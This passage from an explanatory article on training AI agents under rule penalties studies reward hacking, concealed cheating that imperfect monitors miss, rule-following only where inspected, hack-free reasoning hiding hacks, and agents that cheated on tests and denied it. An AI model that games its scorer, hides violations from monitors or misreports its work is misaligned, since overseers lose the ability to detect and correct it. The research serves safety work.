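The penalty does restore honest work on tasks that the agent is confident it can solve, because honest success there earns more reward than concealed cheating. In Hochberg's example, concealed cheating becomes the better choice once the agent thinks a task has more than an 8% chance of being impossible. An agent that judges this chance poorly will therefore also cheat on tasks it could have solved. For the shop, the risk includes customers who look as if they might fail the identity check, as well as those who can't pass it.

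The switch from overt to concealed cheating takes time. If concealed cheating is rare when the penalty begins, overt cheating falls first, and the penalty looks to the developer like a successful fix. The rarer concealed cheating is at the start, the longer it takes to spread.

#### Alternatives to the penalty

Hochberg compares the penalty with two other responses. One is to repair the flaw that lets cheating earn a reward, so that cheating earns nothing whether or not the monitor detects it. In the model, the agent then never gains from concealment. In practice, however, developers can repair only the flaws they find.

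The other response is to reward the agent for reporting that a task is impossible, much like the credit for stopping in Gans and Holden's model, and to have the developer check a sample of the reports. Hochberg simulated this with a single neural network trained on all the tasks. When the reward was introduced together with the penalty, honest reports had not replaced concealed cheating by the end of training in about half of the runs with a basic training algorithm, and in all of the runs with Adam, a widely used one. Rewarding reports from the start of training prevented this in nearly all runs.

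#### Telling a cure from a concealment

A developer would see fewer flags in either case. Hochberg proposes a second monitor that plays no part in training or in choosing between versions of the agent. If it detects concealed cheating more often than the training monitor does, a gap between the two monitors' flag rates shows that some cheating remains. The gap equals the difference in their detection rates multiplied by the share of episodes with concealed cheating. If 4% of episodes contain it, and the monitors detect 60% and 10% of them, the gap is 2 percentage points.

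Agreement between the two monitors is weak evidence that the agent followed the rules, because both may miss the same cheating. The monitors also need to be calibrated on known cases, because a difference in their false alarm rates could otherwise look like concealment.

#### How far the model applies

The model is highly simplified. Its detection rates stay fixed, the disadvantages of cheating enter the training objective directly, and the main version learns separately for each level of confidence. Its numbers are illustrative, not fitted to data. In simulations closer to real training, concealed cheating that was very rare at the start didn't always spread before the run ended. Hochberg accepts that nobody has tested how well the payoff conditions apply to language models.

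A detection rate measured before training may be too high by the end of training, so a model that treats it as fixed may overestimate how many violations are caught. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained reasoning models on goals that conflicted with rules the models later received. In every setting, the models came to produce motivated reasoning, meaning justifications for conclusions that the reward already favoured. Monitors that read this reasoning made more mistakes as training went on. The same monitor could flag a violation when shown only the final answer but approve it when also shown the reasoning.

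### Following a rule only where it counts

*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming any drawback to concealment. It compares an agent that always follows a rule with agents that follow it only where someone would notice a violation. Neither kind loses points for violations in the scored episodes, but the conditional agents collect the task reward they would have given up by always following the rule, so training favours them. When developers correct violations, they remove only the ones they noticed, and the rest continue to earn reward.

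Suppose the shop's scorer never inspects 30% of conversations, perhaps because they arrive through an older system. A new policy, Conditional, behaves like Careful in the inspected conversations and like Shortcut in the others. It resolves 76% of requests, compared with 70% for Careful. The scorer records violations in 1.4% of episodes for both policies, because it misses any violations in the uninspected conversations. Conditional therefore scores 0.06 more than Careful at every λ, although its real violation rate is 4.4% and Careful's is 2%.

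This advantage exists only if the agent can tell the two kinds of conversation apart and training produces a policy that treats them differently. Training can also produce general habits, as when Che and colleagues' model learned to decline easy questions because of its losses on hard ones. A habit of checking identity could likewise carry over from inspected conversations to uninspected ones, but the score slightly favours skipping the check in uninspected conversations.

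### When penalties moved the problem

In October 2026, Google reported that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to what a model wrote in its reasoning during training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small run that was not part of any production model, with results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the course of training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but solutions with features typical of reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of cases in which the reasoning didn't mention the hack rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

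In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scorer, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty stopped the agent from mentioning hacking, but weaker evidence that it increased the hacking itself, since ordinary task reward could also have done that. Dragan and Popa (2026) use the case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A scorer that looks for violations in an agent's reasoning would have recorded an improvement during the penalised run.

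*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAFT, a method intended to use a monitor's verdicts without rewarding the model for evading the monitor. GRAFT adds a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to the model. When the monitor flags an episode, training on that episode can change only the adapter, which the developer deletes after training. Flagged hacks still earn their reward during training, so the model gains no reward by switching to hacks that the monitor would miss.

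*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), the accompanying paper, compares GRAFT with two standard methods, which use a monitor either to penalise flagged episodes or to leave them out of training. Both greatly reduced the hacks the monitor could detect, but high rates of undetectable hacking remained. With GRAFT, one kind of hack appeared in up to 38% of episodes before the researchers removed the adapter. After removal, the rate of all hacks fell nearly to zero, and the model still did the intended tasks better than before training.

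The undetected hacks disappeared too, which the monitor's flags alone can't explain. Apparently training had put both kinds of hack in the same adapter. A violation very different from the flagged ones might not end up there. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors. GRAFT also lets the agent break rules throughout training, so a shop could use it only with simulated refunds.

### When penalties worked

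Other experiments show that an imperfect monitor can be enough. In one comparison, Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, trained on programming problems with a flaw in the scorer that let the model pass without solving them. Without any countermeasure, the model found the flaw within about 100 training steps and ended up exploiting it in 79% of its answers. Before training, it had exploited or tried to exploit the flaw in 0.09% of answers.

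The researchers tried two responses to episodes that a monitor flagged, penalising them or screening them out of the training data. They paired each response with several monitors and ran each combination three times:

| Monitor | Result with a penalty | Result with screening |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | about 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Probe that reads the model's internal activity | 0% hacking | one of three runs learned to hack |
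| Language model as judge | hacking mostly prevented | two of three runs learned to hack |

Screening removes the reward for a flagged hack but doesn't discourage related behaviour, such as failed attempts to hack. These attempts kept increasing under screening even with a perfect monitor. The penalty also discouraged these attempts.

A monitor's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will enforce a rule, because accuracy combines missed violations with false alarms. During training, the judge classified only about half of the episodes correctly, but it caught between 85% and 95% of the hacks. Most of its errors were false alarms. They didn't stop the penalty from working, but they made the model learn less about programming. A developer may reasonably accept that loss when the rule is critical.

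Results also varied between runs. When the researchers made the perfect monitor wrong 10% of the time, penalised models averaged 15% hacking, almost all of it from one run. Most runs either avoided the hack or learned it heavily. In runs that learned it, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training. This could mean that the models learned to avoid the monitor, but there were too few such runs to establish it.

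These results don't contradict the ones for GRAFT. The judge caught most hacks, and the errors added to the perfect monitor were random, so no kind of hack consistently went undetected, whereas GRAFT's monitors consistently missed one kind. The refund calculation shows the same difference between spreading misses evenly and concentrating them in Shortcut. The Qwen3-4B model also almost never hacked at first, so the penalty had to keep hacking rare rather than replace an established behaviour.

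#### Fewer failures at higher penalties

Hochberg's own data include evidence for penalties. They come from training runs released with an earlier project, *The Obfuscation Atlas*, 266 of them with a penalty and 29 without one. Its coding models earned a reward for passing a visible test, while further tests stayed hidden. A probe for deception supplied the penalty. Some models passed the visible test far more often than they passed all the tests, and the table counts the runs in which this gap exceeded 30 percentage points:

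| Penalty weight | Runs with a gap above 30 points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 of 29 | 72% |
| 1 | 46 of 86 | 53% |
| 3 | 31 of 90 | 34% |
| 10 | 13 of 90 | 14% |

Higher penalties were associated with fewer failures, whereas a simple reading of the concealment argument would predict more. A large gap between results on the two kinds of test doesn't prove deliberate cheating, and a small gap can also mean that the model failed both.

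The same runs show that a low detector score is poor evidence that the problem is gone. From the 266 runs with a penalty, Hochberg selected the 119 whose final probe score was at most 0.1. In 75 of them, the gap between visible and full test results still exceeded 10 points. Hochberg then ran the same text through the original, untrained model and applied the probe there. This second check left 67 runs, and 33 of them, about half, still had a gap of more than 10 points.

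#### Good behaviour in one setting

Hubinger (2025) reports a related success from Anthropic, where misalignment scores did not rise in a run with a penalty for hacking. Without the penalty, models that learned to hack in the company's real coding environments went on to misbehave more widely, including by attempting sabotage. Ordinary safety training in chat conversations was less reliable. The models behaved well in chat-like tests but, as Hochberg notes, remained misaligned when they acted as agents. A clean record in test conversations would likewise give a shop only weak evidence of how an agent that can send money will behave.

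### Problems the penalty does not cover

Detecting every violation of one rule doesn't prevent violations of the rules that the scorer leaves out. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show this in *Reward Bias Substitution* with a penalty on length, which can be measured exactly. They trained a 3-billion-parameter chat model with GRPO against a reward model, a second model that rates answers. The score was the rating minus λ points for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8 and four runs at each value.

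The penalty made answers shorter, as intended. The model also expressed more confidence in its answers, and its accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a test with open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. When the model was trained without the penalty (λ = 0), its confidence and accuracy did not change, so the penalty caused the shift.

Lamparth and colleagues argue that reward models favour several superficial features at once, so when a penalty removes the advantage of one, the optimiser relies more on the others. They prove that no evaluation on a fixed set of answers can tell a successful correction from one that has moved the problem elsewhere. Developers have to examine what the newly trained model writes and measure several features, including ones they didn't penalise. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none came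 with enough reported evidence to tell whether the problem had been fixed or moved.

The penalised score for the refund agent uses a fixed measure of task success instead of a reward model, which removes some of these opportunities. But a heavy penalty on unchecked refunds could still push the agent to tell customers falsely that a refund is impossible, if the scorer doesn't count that as a violation.

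Errors in the task reward cause similar problems. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) trained agents on a repair task whose reward came from reports instead of the state of the system. The reported score rose almost to its maximum while actual repair declined and violations increased. If the scorer also missed the violations, such an agent would look better on both the task reward and the penalty.

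### Do the newest models cheat less?

Independent tests from December 2026 suggest that some LLM agents cheat on their tasks. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports results from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison run by the AI safety company Gray Swan. Its test for reward hacking has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The test counts cases in which an agent tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

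In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five of the OpenAI and Anthropic models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates of attempted cheating from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, so they don't measure how far the rate has fallen.

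*Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) studied 44 model versions that faced a conflict between their instructions and a faulty test, and found that versions that cheated less were more likely to mention the conflict in their final reports. Among episodes without cheating, 54.6% of the reports by versions from before July 2026 mentioned it, compared with 87.2% of those by newer versions. This is evidence against the possibility that newer models have only become better at hiding violations, since such models would probably also be less open about the problems they meet.

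None of this shows that penalties produced these results. OpenAI, which had the best result in Gray Swan's test, says that it leaves a training episode's reward unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag the episode, because a penalty could teach models to hide such behaviour. The graders that the company began expanding after the Hugging Face incident may still lower the reward for misconduct they detect.

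## Adaptive weights, constraint-first selection and blocked actions

A developer who doesn't want to calculate λ can set it automatically from the measured violation rate. Two other methods don't use λ. Constraint-first selection discards every candidate agent that breaks the rule too often and keeps the most successful of the rest. Blocking changes the agent's tools so that they won't run forbidden commands.

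### A weight that follows the violation rate

An adaptive multiplier raises or lowers λ to keep violations near a limit, in five steps:

1. Choose a limit d for the violation rate, a starting value for λ and a step size β.
2. Optimise the agent for a while at the current λ.
3. Run a batch of episodes and measure the violation rate v.
4. Change λ to λ + β(v − d), or to 0 if the result is negative.
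5. Return to step 2.

Suppose the shop sets a limit of 3% and a step size of 100, so each percentage point over the limit adds 1 to λ. Suppose also that the optimiser always finds the best-scoring policy among Cautious, Careful and Shortcut. Starting from λ = 1, the first three updates are:

| Update | λ before | Best-scoring policy | Violation rate | Distance from the limit | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
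| 1 | 1 | Shortcut | 10% | 7 points over | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | Careful | 2% | 1 point under | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | Careful | 2% | 1 point under | 6 |

The first update moves λ into the interval from 2.5 to 15, where Careful scores highest, without anyone having to calculate that interval. Careful stays under the limit, so λ then falls by 1 with each update.

Four updates later λ reaches 2, Shortcut scores highest again, and λ jumps to 9. The process then repeats every eight updates, with Careful scoring highest in seven and Shortcut in one. Over a full cycle, violations average exactly 3% and task success averages 72.5%, the highest that any mixture of the three policies can achieve at that limit. But no single agent in the cycle has a 3% violation rate, and a developer who stops at the update where Shortcut scores highest deploys Shortcut. A smaller step size keeps λ closer to 2.5 but leaves these proportions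 the same.

### From robots to chatbots

The method comes from constrained optimisation, where λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) applied it to simulated robots in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*. They change λ much more slowly than the policy, so that the policy has time to adapt to each value. They prove that training settles on a policy within the limit if certain conditions hold, including the demanding assumption that gradual reductions in violations never get stuck above the limit.

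Tessler and colleagues limited the average motor torque of six robots to 25%. The adaptive method met the limit for three of them and exceeded it by at most 1.7 percentage points for the others. A fixed weight of 100 met it for five, but with much lower reward. One running robot scored −2.4 with that weight and 1,547 with the adaptive method. For a walking robot, the adaptive method did worse than no penalty at all. Without a penalty, the robot used 24.6% torque, already within the limit, and scored 3,364. With the adaptive method, it used 25.2% and scored 592. The experiments tried only four fixed weights between 0 and 100, so a better-chosen one might have done well.

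Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought the method to chat models. Crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the researchers trained a model to predict each judgement. They originally aimed to maximise helpfulness while keeping every response on the safe side of the harm model's boundary. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited average harm instead, using an adaptive multiplier to enforce the limit. After three rounds of training, human evaluators rated their 7-billion-parameter model as both more helpful and less harmful than before. Later methods have tried to impose stricter requirements than a limit on the average. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists one that replaces the average with a guarantee at a stated confidence level, and another that constrains the whole distribution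 of harm scores.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used multipliers to balance several measures of text quality. Each measure tracked quality only up to a certain score, after which higher scores went with worse text. They set those scores as targets and used the multipliers to adjust the weights. On dialogue with the small model GPT-2, two of their constrained methods beat the best of ten attempts at fixed weights. Another constrained method did worse, probably because its training was unstable.

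To keep the multipliers steady, Moskovitz and colleagues kept each one between 0 and 1 where the model only had to stay on one side of a target, and between −1 and 1 where it had to hit the target exactly. They also removed most of the momentum from the updates, because the multipliers otherwise stayed high long after the model had met its target. They acknowledge that the theory guarantees convergence only for the average over training, not for the final policy. The refund cycle shows the same difficulty.

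The more recent *ConstrainedSQL* applies the idea to reward hacking. It adjusts the balance between rewards and constraints during the training of models to write database queries, a task in which a model can score highly on a badly designed reward without solving the problem.

### CAPO: adaptive weights for system prompts

In August 2026, Dong and colleagues published CAPO, which applies adaptive multipliers to prompt search. Each limit gets its own multiplier. In the main experiments, the method works as follows:

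1. Start with one system prompt and set every multiplier to 1.
2. Run the agent with each prompt in the pool, and measure its task success and each of its costs.
3. Score each prompt as its task success minus, for each limit, the multiplier times the distance above the limit. A cost below its limit adds to the score.
4. Draw four prompts at random, favouring high scores. For each, one language model summarises the failures and violations, and another writes two new versions.
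5. Test the new versions and find the best-scoring prompt in the enlarged pool. For each limit, add 4 times that prompt's distance above the limit to the multiplier, and keep the result between 0 and 10.
6. Keep the six best prompts and repeat for up to six rounds.

The multipliers affect both the ranking and the rewriting, because the rewriting model receives them to show which failures matter most. That model could have written point values for failures into the agent's instructions, but the CAPO prompts published for the airline tasks contain ordinary guidance and no such values.

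#### Results on customer service

The main test used the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench with two models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1. The limits covered transfers to a human agent, tool calls beyond a reference solution, and prompt length, which could not exceed 5,000 characters. Dong and colleagues based the limits on the initial prompt's costs on separate training tasks and fixed them before the search. CAPO met all of them in all six combinations of domain and model:

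| Domain and model | Transfers per 100 conversations (limit) | Extra tool calls (limit) | Success with initial prompt | Success with CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-5-mini | 5 (35) | 104.9% (105%) | 25% | 45% |
| Airline, GPT-5.1 | 55 (80) | 77.1% (80%) | 55% | 45% |
| Retail, GPT-5-mini | 12.5 (15) | 44.1% (50%) | 50% | 55% |
| Retail, GPT-5.1 | 2.5 (5) | 41.4% (50%) | 62.5% | 62.5% |
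| Telecom, GPT-5-mini | 62.5 (65) | 34.0% (250%) | 40% | 50% |
| Telecom, GPT-5.1 | 45 (65) | 35.2% (80%) | 60% | 75% |

A variant that used a different method to choose which prompts to rewrite met the limits in three combinations. Two searches with fixed weights, GEPA and an older method called APO, each met them in one. MOPO, which ranks prompts by Pareto dominance instead of a weighted score, met them in none. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.1, the best CAPO prompt within the limits had a success rate 10 points lower than the initial prompt's, which contradicts the paper's claim that such prompts always at least matched the initial rate.

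CAPO found prompts that met the limits on these test tasks, but Dong and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee the prompts will meet the limits in use. The airline test had only 20 tasks, and the other two had 40 each. With GPT-5-mini on the airline tasks, extra tool calls came to 104.9% against a limit of 105%, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the true average is almost as likely to be above the limit as below it.

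Counting only prompts that meet every limit also exaggerates the difference between the methods. On the telecom tasks with GPT-5.1, for example, MOPO's prompt met both limits on the agent's behaviour and failed only because it was about 740 characters too long. The fixed-weight searches used a weight of 1 for every cost, so the comparison doesn't show how tuned fixed weights would perform.

CAPO needs tuning too. Of the four step sizes tested, only a step size of 4 met the limits on both the airline and telecom tasks. When Dong and colleagues added random errors to the costs used in the updates, CAPO broke at least one limit on the airline and telecom tasks, whether the errors were small or large. On the retail tasks, it met the limits with small errors but not with large ones. However, telling the rewriting model the limits without using adaptive weights was no substitute, as it produced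 207% extra tool calls on the airline tasks.

#### Limits on costs, not critical rules

None of the limits in the main test is a critical rule. An extra tool call does little harm, and an agent that transfers 55 customers per 100 conversations can be acceptable. Dong and colleagues say that prompt optimisation doesn't replace hard safeguards for irreversible or high-stakes actions.

Their chatbot experiment did include a safety limit, which allowed the model to fail to refuse at most 5% of harmful requests. The initial prompt failed on 0.8% of them, about one request in 128. Standard CAPO reduced this to zero, but the variant's prompt failed on 3.1%, about four requests. The variant stayed within its limit and cut wrongful refusals of harmless requests from 17.2% to 10.2%. The failure counts are tiny, but a limit does permit this kind of trade, so 5% is the wrong limit for a developer who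 wants no failures.

#### Comparison with fixed weights in training

Dong and colleagues also trained the rewriting model with GRPO, using adaptive multipliers, and compared this with training the agent directly under fixed weights. For a 32-billion-parameter agent, both a lighter and a heavier set of fixed weights met every limit in all three domains. But compared with the initial prompt, the heavier set reduced task success from 15% to 0% on airline tasks, from 45% to 12.5% on retail and from 25% to 2.5% on telecom. The best adaptive prompts met the same limits with success rates of 25% on airline tasks, 45% on retail and 30% on telecom.

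With an 8-billion-parameter agent, each set of fixed weights met all the limits in only one domain, while the adaptive method met them in all three. These results are good evidence that one set of weights doesn't transfer well between tasks and models. They are weaker evidence that adapting the weights helps, because the adaptive method changed the prompt while the fixed-weight method changed the agent.

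### The case for a fixed penalty on the excess

Pandit and colleagues argue that the multiplier λ doesn't need to adapt. In their view, a guarantee about the average over training is of little use, because a developer can't average the many versions of a large model into one. They keep λ fixed and penalise only violations above the limit.

In the refund example with a limit of 3%, only Shortcut loses points, so Careful scores highest at every λ above about 2.9, even at 1,000. With an ordinary penalty, Cautious would score highest at any λ above 15.

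#### The bound

Their bound, which keeps the excess to at most ε if λ is at least the maximum reward divided by ε, has a short proof:

1. Suppose the best-scoring policy exceeds the limit by more than ε.
2. Its penalty is then larger than λε, which is at least the maximum reward, so its score is below zero.
3. A policy within the limit has no penalty, so its score is at least zero.
4. The supposed best policy therefore isn't the best.

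Step 3 requires non-negative rewards, but the theorem allows negative ones. If rewards can be as low as minus the maximum, λ has to be twice as large. The proof also assumes that some policy meets the limit and that the optimiser finds the exact best policy. A multiplier's guarantees also depend on idealised training, so these assumptions alone aren't a reason to prefer either method.

In practice, Pandit and colleagues apply the penalty whenever the average in the current batch exceeds the limit, so whether it applies can depend on chance. With batches of 100 episodes and a limit of 3%, a policy that breaks the rule in 5% of episodes would avoid the penalty in 26% of batches. Careful, which breaks the rule in 2% of episodes and so is within the limit, would receive it in 14%. An adaptive multiplier adds up the excess over many batches, so chance errors partly cancel out.

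#### The experiments

The reported improvement over Safe RLHF is large. On JailbreakBench, a set of 200 prompts that try to get around a model's safety training, unsafe answers fell from 43% to 8.5%. But Pandit and colleagues had changed two things, the penalty and the model that scores harm. They also tested each change separately, and human evaluators judged the answers:

| Harm model | Penalty | Safe answers | Safe and helpful answers |
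|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed, on the excess | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New | Adaptive | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New | Fixed, on the excess | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The fixed penalty did better with both harm models, by 10.5 and 20.5 percentage points, and a separate safety classifier ranked the four combinations in the same order. These results support the fixed penalty in chat training. However, Pandit and colleagues chose its weight of 20 after trying several values, and a multiplier's step size would need similar tuning.

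The theorem probably doesn't explain the improvement. At λ = 30, all the answers were safe by the harm model's score, but many became less helpful. In theory, a larger λ adds no penalty for a policy that is already within the limit. The limit itself is also unclear, because the new harm model gives each answer a probability of being harmful, yet the listed thresholds are negative (−0.4 and −0.5). If the minus sign only follows Safe RLHF's notation, the limit is very loose, and a model could give clearly harmful answers to four prompts in ten and still meet it. If the sign is literal, the penalty always applies, and the method is an ordinary fixed penalty.

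The experiments also provide little evidence about agents that rarely break rules. Chat models gave unsafe answers to a large share of these prompts, so most batches would contain some. With an agent that breaks a rule in 1% of episodes, the on-off penalty has far fewer violations to act on.

### Limits that a multiplier handles badly

With a limit of exactly zero, an adaptive multiplier can never fall, because no violation rate is below zero. In the refund example, λ would rise from 1 to 11, then 13, then 15, where Careful ties with Cautious. One more update with Careful raises λ above 15, and the agent refuses every hard case from then on. This is correct under a hard constraint if Cautious is the only policy with no violations. But a language model may have no policy with a violation rate of exactly zero. In that case, λ keeps rising for as long as training records violations, and the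 developer faces all the problems of a very large penalty.

A limit above zero can also be impossible to meet. Dong and colleagues tightened the airline limit on extra tool calls from 100% to 50%. The multiplier rose to its cap of 10, but no prompt in the search met the limit. With the final prompt, the agent made 92% extra calls, more than the 80% under the looser limit, and transferred customers 95 times per 100 conversations, up from 20. Girgis and colleagues had a similar problem with a multiplier in their driving tests.

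The limit also applies only to an average, so an agent can meet it overall while breaking the rule often during part of training or with one group of customers. In the refund example, the first agent breaks the rule in 10% of its episodes before λ changes. That is harmless in a simulation, but with real customers the agent would be issuing unchecked refunds.

Missed violations can do more damage here than under a large fixed penalty. Suppose the scorer catches only a quarter of Shortcut's violations. Shortcut's recorded rate is then 2.5%, under the limit of 3%, so λ falls to zero and the optimiser maximises task success alone. If the scorer catches the same share D of every policy's violations, a developer who knows D can correct for this by multiplying the limit by D, but this correction doesn't work if the share varies between policies.

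### Constraint-first selection

Constraint-first selection applies the limit directly to finished candidates, which can be prompts from a search or versions saved during training. The developer tests each candidate, discards those with a violation rate over the limit, and picks the one with the highest task reward from the rest. Among the original three policies, this method selects Careful with a limit of 3% and Cautious with a limit of zero.

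This procedure needs no λ because it never adds the two measures. It can therefore select a policy such as Hesitant, which no fixed weight selects. It also handles the cycling of an adaptive multiplier, because the developer can save the agent after every update and discard the versions that were over the limit.

Pandit and colleagues use a similar method each time their model answers a prompt. The model writes ten answers, and the software subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer whose own harm score is over the limit, then returns the best. With a large enough penalty, this is constraint-first selection among the ten. In a test on 80 prompts, 73 of the chosen answers were both safe and helpful, compared with 44 when the same procedure used Safe RLHF. An agent could choose between proposed tool calls in the same way, as long as it chooses before running any of them.

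#### What it needs and costs

Testing takes the most resources. Careful's true violation rate is 2%, and the shop needs about 1,600 episodes to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the rate is under 3%. Selective, at 0.5%, needs only about 160. Policies close to the limit therefore take many more episodes to approve, and the developer still has to test the winner on fresh episodes because a candidate can win on a small sample by luck.

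The limit can also exclude a candidate over a trivial difference. Dong and colleagues compare methods constraint-first, by task success among the prompts that meet every limit. On the retail tasks with GPT-5.1, this excludes a MOPO prompt with 75% success because it used 53.8% extra tool calls, above the limit of 50%, and was about 500 characters too long. The best prompt within the limits had 67.5% success. A developer may want this strictness for a critical rule, but a weighted score probably reflects their preferences better for a limit on tool calls.

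Selection can't improve a pool of bad candidates. If all of them exceed the limit, the procedure returns nothing, although a developer can rank them by how far they exceed it and keep searching from the closest. Selection also doesn't determine how reinforcement learning should change the model's weights. It works best as the last step, after another method has produced the candidates. It also relies on recorded violations, so if the scorer misses three-quarters of Shortcut's violations, Shortcut falls within the 3% limit and is selected.

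### Blocked actions

Software between the model and its tools can stop a forbidden action before it happens. The refund agent's model can still write a refund command when the customer's identity hasn't been checked, but the software looks for a completed identity check on the customer's record before running the command. If it finds none, it rejects the command and returns an error message that names the missing step.

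Blocking unchecked refunds makes Shortcut the most useful agent, although it had looked the most dangerous. Shortcut breaks the rule in 10 of every 100 episodes. Even if all of those episodes now fail, it still resolves at least 80% of requests with no unchecked refunds, while Careful resolves at least 68%. The developer can now optimise task reward without a penalty for this rule. An unchecked refund command gets no reward, so further training would favour doing the check.

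The error message matters for that training, because agents in Li and Shi's file test never learned the correct procedure from rewards alone when forbidden writes failed silently. A message that names the missing check gives the agent a way to continue. Developers should also count blocked attempts, since an agent that often tries to skip the check is poorly suited to any system without the block.

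#### What blocking needs

The block must cover every route to the forbidden result. If the agent can also issue store credit or cut an order's price to zero, it can give customers money without the refund command, and optimisation will make it use those routes more often if they raise task reward.

The checking program also needs evidence the agent can't fabricate. A block that accepts whatever details the agent enters would not have stopped Sah and colleagues' shop agent, which invented a customer. It is safer to have the customer type the details into a form that sends them straight to the program.

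The block also has to be secure. The agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations got past the network restrictions they worked under. A refund agent has far fewer tools and no reason to look for weaknesses in software, but its block is still only as reliable as the code and permissions that enforce it.

Blocking is also inflexible. The program will block a legitimate refund if the customer's records are wrong, so the shop needs a human who can authorise exceptions. Someone also has to update the program whenever the rule or the tools change.

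#### Rules that a program cannot check

A program can enforce a rule if the command and the stored records contain everything it needs to decide. Many rules meet this condition only in part:

| Rule | What a program can block | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Check identity before any refund | A refund without a matching check on record | Whether someone else is using the customer's details |
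| Get an explicit "yes" before any change | A change before the customer presses a confirmation button | Whether the customer understood the change |
| Get a manager's approval for refunds above $500 | A larger refund, or several that add up to more, without approval | Whether the reason given for the refund is true |
| Never give a customer false information | A price or date that differs from the database | Whether everything else in the reply is true |

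Redesigning the tool can move part of a rule into the middle column. For example, adding a consent button lets a program easily record consent that it couldn't reliably detect in a customer's message. Rules about the meaning or truth of free text are the hardest to convert.

For those rules, a second language model can read each reply and withhold the ones it classifies as violations. If this filter catches 90% of violations, it reduces a violation rate of 2% to 0.2%, but it also adds some delay and wrongly withholds some replies. If the agent is trained with the filter on, violations that the filter misses still earn their full task reward, and training can make them more common. The developer still has to measure how many violations get through, using a different check from the filter.
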